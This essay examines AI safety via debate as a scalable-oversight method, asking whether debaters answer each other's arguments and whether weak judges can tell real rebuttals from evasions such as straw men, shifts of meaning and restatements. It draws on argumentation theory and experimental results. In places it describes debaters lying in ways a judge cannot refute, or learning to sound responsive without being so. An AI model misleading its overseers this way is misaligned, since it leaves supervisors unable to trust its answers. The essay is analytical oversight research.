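# Talking Past Each Other in AI Debate: Whether Debaters Answer the Argument and Whether Judges Notice

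## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and why replies matter

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less, or reasons less well, than they do picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the hope is that the judge does not have to find them.

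Debate only works as a way to supervise AI if the debaters answer each other's arguments. If they argue past each other, the judge gets two one-sided cases, and a judge who cannot tell a rebuttal from a change of subject won't notice.

### The supervision problem

Language models learn much of their behaviour from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. If raters can't tell good outputs from bad ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, "scalable oversight", as supplying labels, rewards or critiques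 that stay reliable once models have overtaken people. Automatic checks often can't solve it, because many tasks have fuzzy descriptions that call for human judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks still, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might be wrong in ways the person also can't see, so something has to criticise that criticism in turn, and this sequence ends in debate.

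### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The original rules let them give the same one; most later experiments force them apart.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

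The arguing is mainly for training. Afterwards a system can state its answer and stop at step 2.

In practice the reward is usually a matter of degree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample a judge model's verdict eight times. One player proposes a solution to a mathematics problem and receives the share *r* of favourable votes, while the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes are favourable, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

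Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement responds to the one before it and would settle the matter if it went unanswered. If Alice had instead used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska and she didn't answer it.

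A debater also doesn't have to answer everything. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they drop. This rule keeps debates short because the players follow one contested line through a huge tree of possible arguments. It also complicates measuring evasion, since a debater who ignores nine points out of ten can be playing perfectly. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find the rule unintuitive. A judge who has just seen one of Bob's points refuted may still believe him because another of his points was moving.

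The theoretical case for debate has the same structure. Replace the human judge with a fast, error-free algorithm *H*, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. In a two-statement debate on question *q*, Alice can win if

$$\exists x\ \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has some opening *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. More rounds add more alternating quantifiers. With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, best play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who merely checks a single answer reaches only the class NP, which is widely believed to be much smaller. All the extra power comes from the "for every *y*", and in a real debate a single opponent has to stand in for it. If Bob misses the best reply, or *H* misjudges it, the guarantee is gone. Irving and colleagues offer the result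 as an analogy and leave the behaviour of real judges to experiment.

### Two conditions in one assumption

Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Later the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked for evidence on whether this holds outside easily checked facts and whether people can judge debaters who are more skilled than they are at persuasion and deception.

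In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters see a photograph and the judge doesn't. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. This addresses Bob's explanation, which she would not have done by repeating that the animal is a cat. But exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

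So the assumption holds only if a debater finds and attacks the real flaw and the judge can tell that this has happened, and either condition can fail.

| The reply | The judge | What the judge learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the real flaw | Sees that it does | The argument fails, and where it fails |
| Hits the real flaw | Doesn't see it | Nothing; the bad argument keeps its force with its refutation sitting in the transcript |
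| Misses | Sees that it misses | The argument is still unanswered, which favours it only if this opponent would probably have found a flaw |
| Misses | Takes it for a hit | Something false: an unanswered argument now looks refuted |

A little probability shows how the two conditions combine. Let *d* be the chance that the opponent's reply hits the flaw when the argument has one. Let *h* be the chance that the judge credits a reply that hits, and *m* the chance that the judge credits a reply that misses. Against a sound argument every attack misses. So a judge who thinks a refutation has taken place should multiply the odds that the argument is flawed by

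$$\frac{dh+(1-d)m}{m}=1+\frac{d\,(h-m)}{m}.$$

If *d* is zero, or if *h* equals *m*, the factor is 1 and the judge has learned nothing. A strong opponent doesn't make up for a poor judge, nor a good judge for a weak opponent. With the invented values *d* = 0.8, *h* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.1, the factor is 7.4. It drops to about 1.6 if the judge falls for half of all misses (*m* = 0.5), and to 1.8 if the judge stays good but the opponent is very weak (*d* = 0.1).

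*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Neither was true in the other two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters alone. Five pairings is also a small sample.

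Irving and colleagues foresaw problems with both the debaters and the judges. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies he can't refute, which is one reason to have a model debate a copy of itself. Training could also go in circles if both agents become honest and forget how to catch lies because they get no practice, so that the first to lie again wins. Judges could be biased, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

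The experiment in the 2018 paper couldn't settle whether debaters answer each other's arguments or whether judges notice when they don't. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, a big improvement. But the programs debated without language, so they couldn't misquote each other and had few ways to dodge a point.

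### The usual experiment

Testing debate requires a judge who is worse at the task than the debaters, and a known right answer to score the judge against. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts, who only check the outcome at the end. An answer key can replace the experts. Irving and colleagues had already suggested a shortcut for creating the gap between debaters and judge, which was to use debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better.

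In most studies, the debaters read a long story from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, while the judge sees only the question, two candidate answers and whatever the debaters reveal. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested an early form with one written argument per side. Michael and colleagues then ran full debates between people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the final probability they assigned to the right answer and *t* was the number of times they had asked for another round. They picked the right answer in 84% of debates.

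Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A tool checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

The tool checks a quotation's wording but not whether a debater has interpreted it correctly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling. One debater quotes a character's plans for children and a community as proof that they are missionaries settling new planets, while the other quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars as proof that they are after money.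 In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, in almost the same words. Both replies look like rebuttals, and the judge can't read the story to check them.

The hidden text has other limits. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* notes that in a long enough debate the debaters would end up quoting the entire story, which the judge could have read instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that future systems will differ from their supervisors in reasoning and skill as well as in access to documents. Across nine tasks, they found that debate beat unaided judging when there was a hidden article, but had little or no advantage when there wasn't. Hidden-text debates therefore probably succeed partly because the debaters give the judge evidence, which they can do without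 answering each other.

More recent experiments often drop the hidden text. The mathematics debates that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used for training have neither hidden text nor assigned sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most weaker AI judges showed no comparable improvement, and some got worse.

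### Taking the opponent away

A judge in a debate sees evidence for both answers, sees it side by side, and reads each debater's replies to the other. To find out which of these helps the judge, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which an adviser argues for an assigned answer with no opponent.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half the time. Their judges could question the consultant, and were right 74% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as these judges. But an ordinary chatbot isn't told to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues think this makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also tested *open consultancy*, where the consultant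 picks its own answer.

Arnesen and colleagues call the basic arrangement *single consultancy* (their version leaves out the judge's questions) and add two stronger ones. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge evaluates a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A 80% after hearing A's adviser, and answer B 70% after hearing B's. The second verdict leaves 30% for A, so A wins narrowly with an average of 55%. Averaging reduces the harm done by a judge who tends to believe whoever is talking. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases in one transcript, but neither adviser has seen the other's arguments.

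Double consultancy is the most useful comparison because it gives the judge nearly everything a debate does except the replies. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate did only slightly better, so refutation seems to have had little effect on their judge. However, their consultants, unlike their debaters, had trained without an opponent, so the speeches could differ for reasons unrelated to refutation.

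### The other thing called debate

"Debate" also refers to a separate line of research, *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own to reach a better joint answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) did this without a judge or assigned sides in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of a ChatGPT-era model solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems after two rounds, compared with 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among several.

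Those gains have not held up well. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) separates the two purposes of debate and cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated independent sampling. The theory is unsettled too. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two proofs from 2025. One shows that discussion converges on the truth, given a correct starting point, and the other shows that exchange among identical, equally placed models brings no expected improvement.

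In multi-agent debate, a model that hears a good objection should change its answer, but an oversight debater with an assigned side keeps arguing however good the objection is, and what matters is the objection's effect on the judge. Transcripts of multi-agent debate can therefore help show whether models take in each other's arguments, although a model may also change its answer merely to conform. These transcripts provide no evidence about whether a judge would notice an evasion.

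*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) falls in between. It keeps the weaker judge but tells the models to cooperate. They are asked to identify where they disagree, examine the evidence, and either agree or isolate the crux, the disputed point that would settle the rest if resolved. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

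## How a reply can miss the argument it answers

A reply can expose a flaw in an argument only if it addresses that argument. A *responsive reply* addresses a premise, an inference or the conclusion of the argument the other debater actually made. Many replies don't do this but still sound like answers, as an invented example shows.

Alice and Bob are debating whether a bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries. Alice argues that it is:

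1. In a test in March, the bridge held 50 tonnes.
2. Nothing has changed since.
3. What holds 50 tonnes holds 40.
4. So the bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries.

Bob has to argue that it isn't. He might reply in any of these ways:

| Bob's reply | What it does to Alice's argument | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| A barge struck a pier in June. | Attacks premise 2 | Responsive: premise attack |
| The test load stood still, and lorries move. | Attacks the step from the premises to the conclusion | Responsive: undercut |
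| An identical bridge failed at 35 tonnes. | Attacks the conclusion | Responsive: rebuttal |
| The test report contains a typing error. | Nothing | Surface reply |
| Alice thinks this bridge can carry any weight for ever, and no bridge can. | Attacks a claim she didn't make | Straw man |
| The bridge isn't safe, because it has no railings and a child could fall off. | Attacks a claim in which "safe" means something else | Shift of meaning |
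| Heavy lorries would ruin the village. | Answers whether lorries should use the bridge | Reply to a different question |
| As Bob said at the start, the bridge is ninety years old, and old bridges are dangerous. | Leaves it where it was | Restatement |

### What a responsive reply attacks

Alice's argument, like most useful arguments, is *defeasible*. Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning* that new information can oblige someone to give up the conclusion of such an argument without giving up any of its premises. For example, a traveller who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white. If the traveller then sees a black swan in Australia, they have to give up that conclusion, but it remains true that every swan they had seen before was white.

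Pollock calls such information a *defeater* and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater, like the black swan, is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference without giving a reason to deny the conclusion. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning removes a reason to believe that some swans aren't white, but it doesn't show that all swans are white, since incompetent people are sometimes right by accident. Bob does the same when he points out that the test load stood still. The March test took place, and the bridge may well be safe, but the test is now a weaker reason to think so.

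Pollock doesn't need a separate category for attacks on premises, because in his account nearly every premise is the conclusion of an earlier inference, all the way back to perception. For example, Alice hasn't watched the bridge continuously since March, so her premise "Nothing has changed since" relies on what Pollock calls temporal projection, the assumption that something true a while ago is still true. People make the same assumption when they compare two clock towers by looking at one and then the other. The barge gives Alice a reason to stop assuming that the bridge is unchanged.

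Formal systems classify the attacks differently. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses ASPIC+, a system for building arguments out of premises and rules, which has three categories: undermining a premise, undercutting a rule and rebutting a conclusion. *ABDA-NL* (2026) uses a variant that treats attacking a premise as rebutting a smaller argument inside the larger one. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two kinds of attack leave out some important ones. For instance, the complaint that an argument is circular doesn't fit well under either kind.

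Whether a reply is a premise attack or an undercut also depends on how fully someone writes the argument out. If Alice had added that a bridge that holds a standing weight will carry a moving lorry of the same weight, Bob's remark about moving lorries would have attacked that premise. Pollock recommends spelling out every premise for this kind of analysis. Debaters rarely do, so two careful readers could classify the same reply differently, though they should still agree that it is responsive.

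A judge has to assess rebuttals and undercuts differently. In both formal systems, a rebuttal succeeds only if it is at least as strong as the argument it attacks, whereas an undercut succeeds whatever its strength. To assess Bob's rebuttal, the judge has to weigh a test of this bridge against the failure of its twin, which takes some knowledge of bridges. The judge can follow his undercut just by seeing that a standing load differs from a moving one. But real undercuts come in degrees. The test load was a quarter heavier than the lorry, so if motion adds less than 25% to the load, the lorry still strains the bridge less than the test did (40 × 1.25 = 50). Alice could point this out, and the judge would then need some knowledge of bridges to assess the undercut too.

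Philosophers also disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter has force only when combined with a belief about what the original belief was based on, while a rebuttal works by itself. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock. Whoever is right, Sturgeon's point seems a fair warning about judges. Anybody would worry about a rebuttal such as the failure of an identical bridge. But a judge who has forgotten that Alice's case rests on the load test would make little of the remark that the test load stood still.

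### What stands when nothing attacks it

If we know which arguments attack which, we can calculate which ones a sceptical reader should accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, represents an exchange as a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them. A set *S* defends an argument *X* if every argument that attacks *X* is attacked by some member of *S*. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. In a finite exchange, starting from the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes gives the *grounded extension*, which is the set of arguments the sceptical reader accepts.

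Let *A* be Alice's argument and *B* the news about the barge, which attacks *A*. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so

$$F(\varnothing)=\{B\},\qquad F(\{B\})=\{B\}.$$

Alice's argument is out. Now suppose she replies with *D*: divers examined the pier in July and found no damage. *D* attacks *B*, and nothing attacks *D*. This gives

$$F(\varnothing)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{A,D\},\qquad F(\{A,D\})=\{A,D\},$$

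and her original argument is back. If Bob had instead brought up the typing error, *T*, there would have been no attacks at all, and *F*(∅) would have been {*A*, *T*}. The sceptical reader accepts both: the report contains a typing error, and the bridge is safe.

Bob's rebuttal, by contrast, the argument from the identical bridge (*R*), attacks Alice's conclusion, but her argument also attacks his. If they are about equally strong, each has an attacker, *F*(∅) is empty, and the reader accepts neither. In Dung's example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another that he wasn't because he was a Republican. Pollock likewise says that if two reliable people come into a windowless room, and one reports rain while the other denies it, it is sensible to form no belief about the weather.

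An undercut can break such a tie. Bob's point about the standing load, *U*, attacks *A*, and nothing attacks *U*. With *U* added, *F*(∅) = {*U*} and *F*({*U*}) = {*R*, *U*}, so the argument from the identical bridge, *R*, now stands because *U* attacks its only attacker, *A*.

In double consultancy, two advisers argue for different answers without seeing each other's arguments. If the answers exclude each other, any case for one is also a case against the other, so the judge gets attacks on both conclusions without any exchange between the advisers. An opponent who has read the argument is mainly useful for finding a weak premise or a bad inference. If debaters mostly attack conclusions, we shouldn't expect debate to do much better than double consultancy. The small difference that Arnesen and colleagues found between the two methods fits this, though it doesn't show what their debaters were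 attacking.

Dung's method treats each argument as a point with no internal structure and takes the list of attacks as given. A judge who thinks the typing error damages Alice's case has in effect added an attack from *T* to *A*. The same calculation then gives {*T*}, which excludes Alice's argument. The judge has reasoned correctly from a mistaken list of attacks, and the method can't correct that list.

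An argument may also stand only because nobody thought of the right attack. *ABDA-NL* describes a two-player version of the calculation, in which a proponent can force a win for an argument exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension. That guarantee, like the one for an ideal debate, assumes an opponent who misses nothing on the list, and it doesn't cover objections that aren't on the list. When a debate has a fixed number of turns, the last speaker's final argument also stands by default, because nobody gets a chance to attack it, so a judge shouldn't give its survival much weight.

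### Ways of missing

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a theory of argument called pragma-dialectics, which classifies replies that miss the argument by the rules they break. It starts from a discussion in which one party defends a standpoint, another doubts it, and the two try to settle the matter on its merits. In *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, van Eemeren lists ten rules for such a discussion and treats breaking any of them as a fallacy.

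Two of the rules cover much of what Bob does wrong. His straw man breaks the standpoint rule, which requires an attack to relate to the standpoint that the other party really put forward. The relevance rule requires a party to defend its own standpoint only with arguments related to it. Bob's standpoint is that the bridge isn't safe. The ruin of the village is a reason for keeping lorries off the bridge, but it doesn't show that the bridge is unsafe. Bob may think that the debate is about the wrong question. In *How to Disagree* (2008), the essayist Paul Graham accepts that the original argument can miss the heart of the matter, but adds that anyone who replies to something else for that reason should say so.

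Van Eemeren gives a real example of a reply that doesn't answer the argument. In the Canadian House of Commons in 1970, Prime Minister Trudeau declined to send a government jet to Biafra because it would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. Hees, a member known for his drinking, objected that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered that it might not have to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. The joke was about refueling, the detail under dispute, but it didn't address Hees's claim that the plane could make the flight with proper stops.

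An attack on a person can still answer the argument. Simon's warning about Herbert was a proper undercut because Herbert's word was the only reason for the belief. Bob attacks Alice's evidence if he says that the engineer who ran the March test had lost her licence for faking results, but not if he calls Alice a fool, because nothing in her argument depends on her being clever.

#### Straw men and their relatives

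*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) describes three forms of straw man. In the textbook form, a debater distorts what the opponent said and refutes the distortion, as Bob does when he turns "safe for 40-tonne lorries" into "can carry any weight for ever". In the *weak man*, the debater accurately states the worst of the opponent's actual arguments, refutes it, and treats the whole case as refuted. The *hollow man* is an invented argument attributed to nobody in particular, often introduced by "some say". Bob would be using one if he said that some people believe bridges never fall down, and then ridiculed them.

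The rule that a debater need refute only one of the opponent's points can let a weak man succeed. Alice's argument needs all three of its premises, so refuting any one of them defeats it. But suppose she also argues that the bridge's designers rated it for 60 tonnes, and that it looks sturdy. Each of these arguments supports her conclusion on its own. In Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, so Bob doesn't defeat hers by showing only that sturdy-looking bridges sometimes collapse. A judge who applies the one-point rule without checking whether the points depend on each other will reward him anyway.

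Some distortions are harder to spot because they fill a gap the speaker left. Alice never mentioned motion, so Bob might say she assumes it makes no difference to a bridge. She only has to assume that it adds less than a quarter to the load. Van Eemeren lists Bob's exaggeration as the fallacy of magnifying an unexpressed premise. It resembles the undercut about moving lorries, except that here Bob attributes a stronger assumption to Alice than her argument needs.

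Someone can also misrepresent an argument by replacing it with a better one, which Aikin and Casey call an *iron man*. Their example is the Republican politician Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly objected that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's time in office. This was easier to defend, but it wasn't what Cantor had said, and it made Stahl's accurate criticism look like a mistake. Similarly, if a charitable judge silently repairs Alice's argument by supposing that the March test used moving lorries, Bob's good objection will seem to miss the point.

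None of these moves is always a fault. Aikin and Casey note that a music teacher may exaggerate a pupil's bad intonation so the pupil notices it, and that refuting a weak but popular argument can help a discussion. In their view, a straw man becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to end the discussion too early and to make the opponent look unworthy of an answer. In a debate before a judge, whether the reply meets the argument matters more than whether it is a fallacy, since even a well-meant distortion leaves the original argument untested.

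Aikin and Casey (2017) say in *Straw man* that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. A debate judge is better placed to do this than most audiences, because the transcript contains Alice's actual words and the judge can compare them with Bob's version. Experiments are needed to show whether people do compare them. A weak man, in which Bob answers one of Alice's weaker arguments, is harder to detect because he quotes her accurately. The judge has to work out which of Alice's arguments is most important to her case.

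#### When "safe" changes its meaning

Bob's remark about the railings doesn't answer Alice's argument, because she was using "safe" to mean that the bridge will bear the load. The remark may still be true, and it may be a good reason to keep children off the bridge. Van Eemeren's usage rule covers this kind of misunderstanding by requiring both parties to avoid confusing ambiguity and to interpret each other as accurately as they can.

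Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out whether any real disagreement is left. Roughly, he calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word in the sentence means. He takes the classic case from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel are, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, then east, then south, then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

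Chalmers's test is to ban the suspect word and then look for a sentence without it that the parties still dispute, and whose settlement would help to settle the original quarrel. One version replaces the word with numbered substitutes:

- *safe₁*: able to carry a 40-tonne lorry without failing
- *safe₂*: fitted with railings that would stop a child falling off

If Bob accepts that the bridge is safe₁ and Alice accepts that it isn't safe₂, they have nothing left to argue about. If Bob also doubts that it is safe₁, the dispute is only partly verbal, and the part worth debating is whether the bridge is safe₁. The test can fail if the language has no other words for the issue. Chalmers thinks this happens only with very basic terms, and "good" might be one.

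Chalmers also notes that words sometimes matter in their own right, as in laws and contracts. The same is true for a debate judge, who has to answer the question as it was asked and can't just declare the dispute verbal. If the question came from a haulage company, "safe" probably means safe₁. If it came from a school planning a walk for its pupils, Bob has understood the question better than Alice, and her argument is the one that doesn't address it. Even then, he should say that they are using the word differently instead of presenting his point as a refutation of hers.

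#### Saying it again

Restatement is harder to fault. When Bob repeats that the bridge is ninety years old, he distorts nothing, and the bridge's age is somewhat relevant to its safety. He gave a reason for his own answer when he first said this, but repeating it after Alice has described the March test adds no new argument or attack. The test is a good reply to worries about age, so he now needs to explain what is wrong with it.

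If Alice has never dealt with the bridge's age, however, Bob can fairly repeat the point, because it is a *dropped argument*, one that the other side hasn't answered. So the same sentence may be an evasion or a legitimate complaint, depending on what came earlier in the debate.

### Cases near the line

Pointing out the typing error is a surface reply because Alice's argument doesn't depend on the report's spelling. But suppose the error is in the load, and "50 tonnes" should read "30 tonnes". Bob's remark now refutes premise 1, and her whole case fails. Graham rightly says that correcting minor mistakes in names or numbers only discredits an opponent, unless the opposing argument depends on them. A judge has to follow the argument to see whether it does, and can't tell from the reply alone. Van Eemeren makes the more general point that fallacies easily go unnoticed because they can look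 so much like sound moves.

In a middle case, Bob means that people careless enough to misspell "carriageway" may also have misread the gauge, which would weakly undercut the report as a source. If he doesn't state that connection, the judge has to guess whether he is making an argument or just being unpleasant.

Silence is similarly ambiguous. If Alice adds that the mayor is fond of the bridge, Bob loses nothing by ignoring it. In Dung's terms her remark stands, since nothing attacks it, but her conclusion would be as well supported without it. A practical test is to delete the unanswered argument and see whether the case gets weaker. Lawyers disagree about whether to rely on judges to notice when an unanswered argument is irrelevant. In a column for the *ABA Journal*, Bryan Garner quotes Bryan Neal, a litigator in Dallas, who holds that no argument is weak enough to ignore safely, because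 busy generalist judges may not separate the good ones from the bad. A colleague of Neal's also tries to address everything the other side raises. This worry applies with more force to a judge who knows less than the debaters. But a debater who answers everything has less room for the argument that matters.

Attacking the conclusion directly is sometimes enough, although it looks like the weakest form of responsiveness because it leaves the opponent's reasoning untouched. If Bob reports that the bridge collapsed this morning under a 38-tonne lorry, he needn't say whether the barge or the vibration was to blame. Something in Alice's argument must be wrong, and the judge can answer the question without knowing what. Reporting that an identical bridge failed is a much weaker rebuttal, because it leaves the judge wondering why this one held 50 tonnes in March. A debater with evidence like that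 does better to explain the conflict, for example by showing that the other bridge also passed a standing test before it failed.

### Being responsive and being right

A reply can respond directly to an argument and still be false. Bob may have made up the barge. Or the barge may be real but have done no harm, in which case he has refuted "nothing has changed" but the bridge is still safe. Even if he completely refuted Alice's argument, he wouldn't have shown that the bridge is dangerous, since a true conclusion can have bad arguments behind it. Graham says that even the best-constructed replies in his ranking could be completely mistaken.

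A debater can also be right without answering the opponent's argument. Suppose rust has eaten through a girder and nobody knows. Bob's answer is then correct, whether he defends it with the barge, the typing error or the ruin of the village. If the judge rules for Alice because she argued better, the ruling is wrong.

Van Eemeren distinguishes defending a standpoint successfully from showing that it is true. His closure rule requires a party to withdraw its doubts after a successful defence, but he counts it as a fallacy to conclude that a standpoint is true because it was successfully defended, or because the opposite standpoint was not. Some philosophers think this is a defect in his theory, pragma-dialectics. Harvey Siegel has long objected that it neglects whether the resulting belief is justified, and Garssen (2023) defends the theory against him. Siegel's objection has some force for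 AI oversight. If someone asks whether a bridge will hold, two debaters could follow all ten rules from a shared false premise and agree on the wrong answer.

Responsiveness matters because it is evidence about whether an argument is sound. Let *d* again be the chance that Bob hits the flaw when Alice's argument has one. If he finds nothing, he dodges with probability *g* and otherwise invents an objection aimed at her argument. He therefore dodges a sound argument with probability *g* and a flawed one with probability (1 − *d*)*g*. A judge who recognises a dodge should multiply the odds that the argument is flawed by 1 − *d*, whatever *g* is. A dodge lowers a 50% chance of a flaw to about 17% if Bob is a strong opponent (*d* = 0.8), but only to about 47% if he is a very weak one (*d* = 0.1).

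A responsive reply is less dependable. The earlier formula for a credited refutation applies, with *h* = 1 and *m* = 1 − *g*, if the judge can see that the reply addresses the argument but can't tell whether the reply is true. With *d* = 0.8, the factor is 1.8 if Bob dodges half the time when he has nothing to say. If he dodges only a tenth of the time, the factor is about 1.09, which is too small to help much. If a debater has learned always to sound responsive, a responsive reply gives such a judge no information, and the judge still has to find out whether a barge really hit the pier.

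## How often people answer each other's arguments

People who disagree usually spend more time on their own case than on the other person's. In one count, adults discussing the death penalty used about a fifth of their utterances to criticise what their partner had just said, and young teenagers used about a twelfth. Counts from public debates and from arguments between Wikipedia editors are harder to interpret, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as answering an argument rather than merely opposing it.

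### Criticising an argument or offering another

For *The Development of Argumentive Discourse Skill*, Felton and Kuhn (2001) recorded conversations about capital punishment among 31 community-college students and 33 seventh and eighth graders, all from the same poor inner-city population. Each person talked to five different partners over five or six weeks. If two partners disagreed, the researchers asked them to try to agree. The main analysis covers 106 conversations in which the partners started on opposite sides, 51 between adults and 55 between teenagers.

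The coding scheme labels each utterance by what it does with the partner's previous one. Two of the labels separate a reply to an argument from a new argument for one's own side:

- *Counter-C*: the speaker disagrees and criticises what the partner said.
- *Counter-A*: the speaker disagrees and offers an alternative argument.

Suppose someone says that prison makes murderers suffer enough. A reply that they get television and three meals a day would be labelled Counter-C, and a reply that execution is cheaper would be labelled Counter-A. Other labels cover questions, agreement, clarifications and remarks that ignore the partner. Two raters independently labelled about a quarter of the material and agreed 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.85, which is high for this kind of work.

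| Average share of a speaker's utterances | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the partner's statement (Counter-C) | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Disagrees and offers another argument (Counter-A) | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Disagrees without a reason | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Clarifies the speaker's own argument | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Asks the partner to clarify | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Asks the partner to judge a particular case | 3.1% | 8.3% |

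Counter-A, which meets an argument with a different one, is surprisingly rare. It should be common if this were the main way people argued past each other. Across the three kinds of open disagreement, about 84% of the adults' disagreements and 74% of the teenagers' included a criticism of what the partner had said. The teenagers' main weakness was that they seldom challenged their partner at all. They explained their own views and asked about particular cases, such as whether a robber who accidentally shoots bystanders should be executed. Such a question can force an opponent to qualify their position but often leaves their argument intact.

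The teenagers also criticised a partner who agreed with them about as often (8.4%) as one who didn't. Adults criticised an agreeing partner much less often (6.0%) than a disagreeing one (20.4%). So the teenagers probably weren't using criticism to weaken an opposing case.

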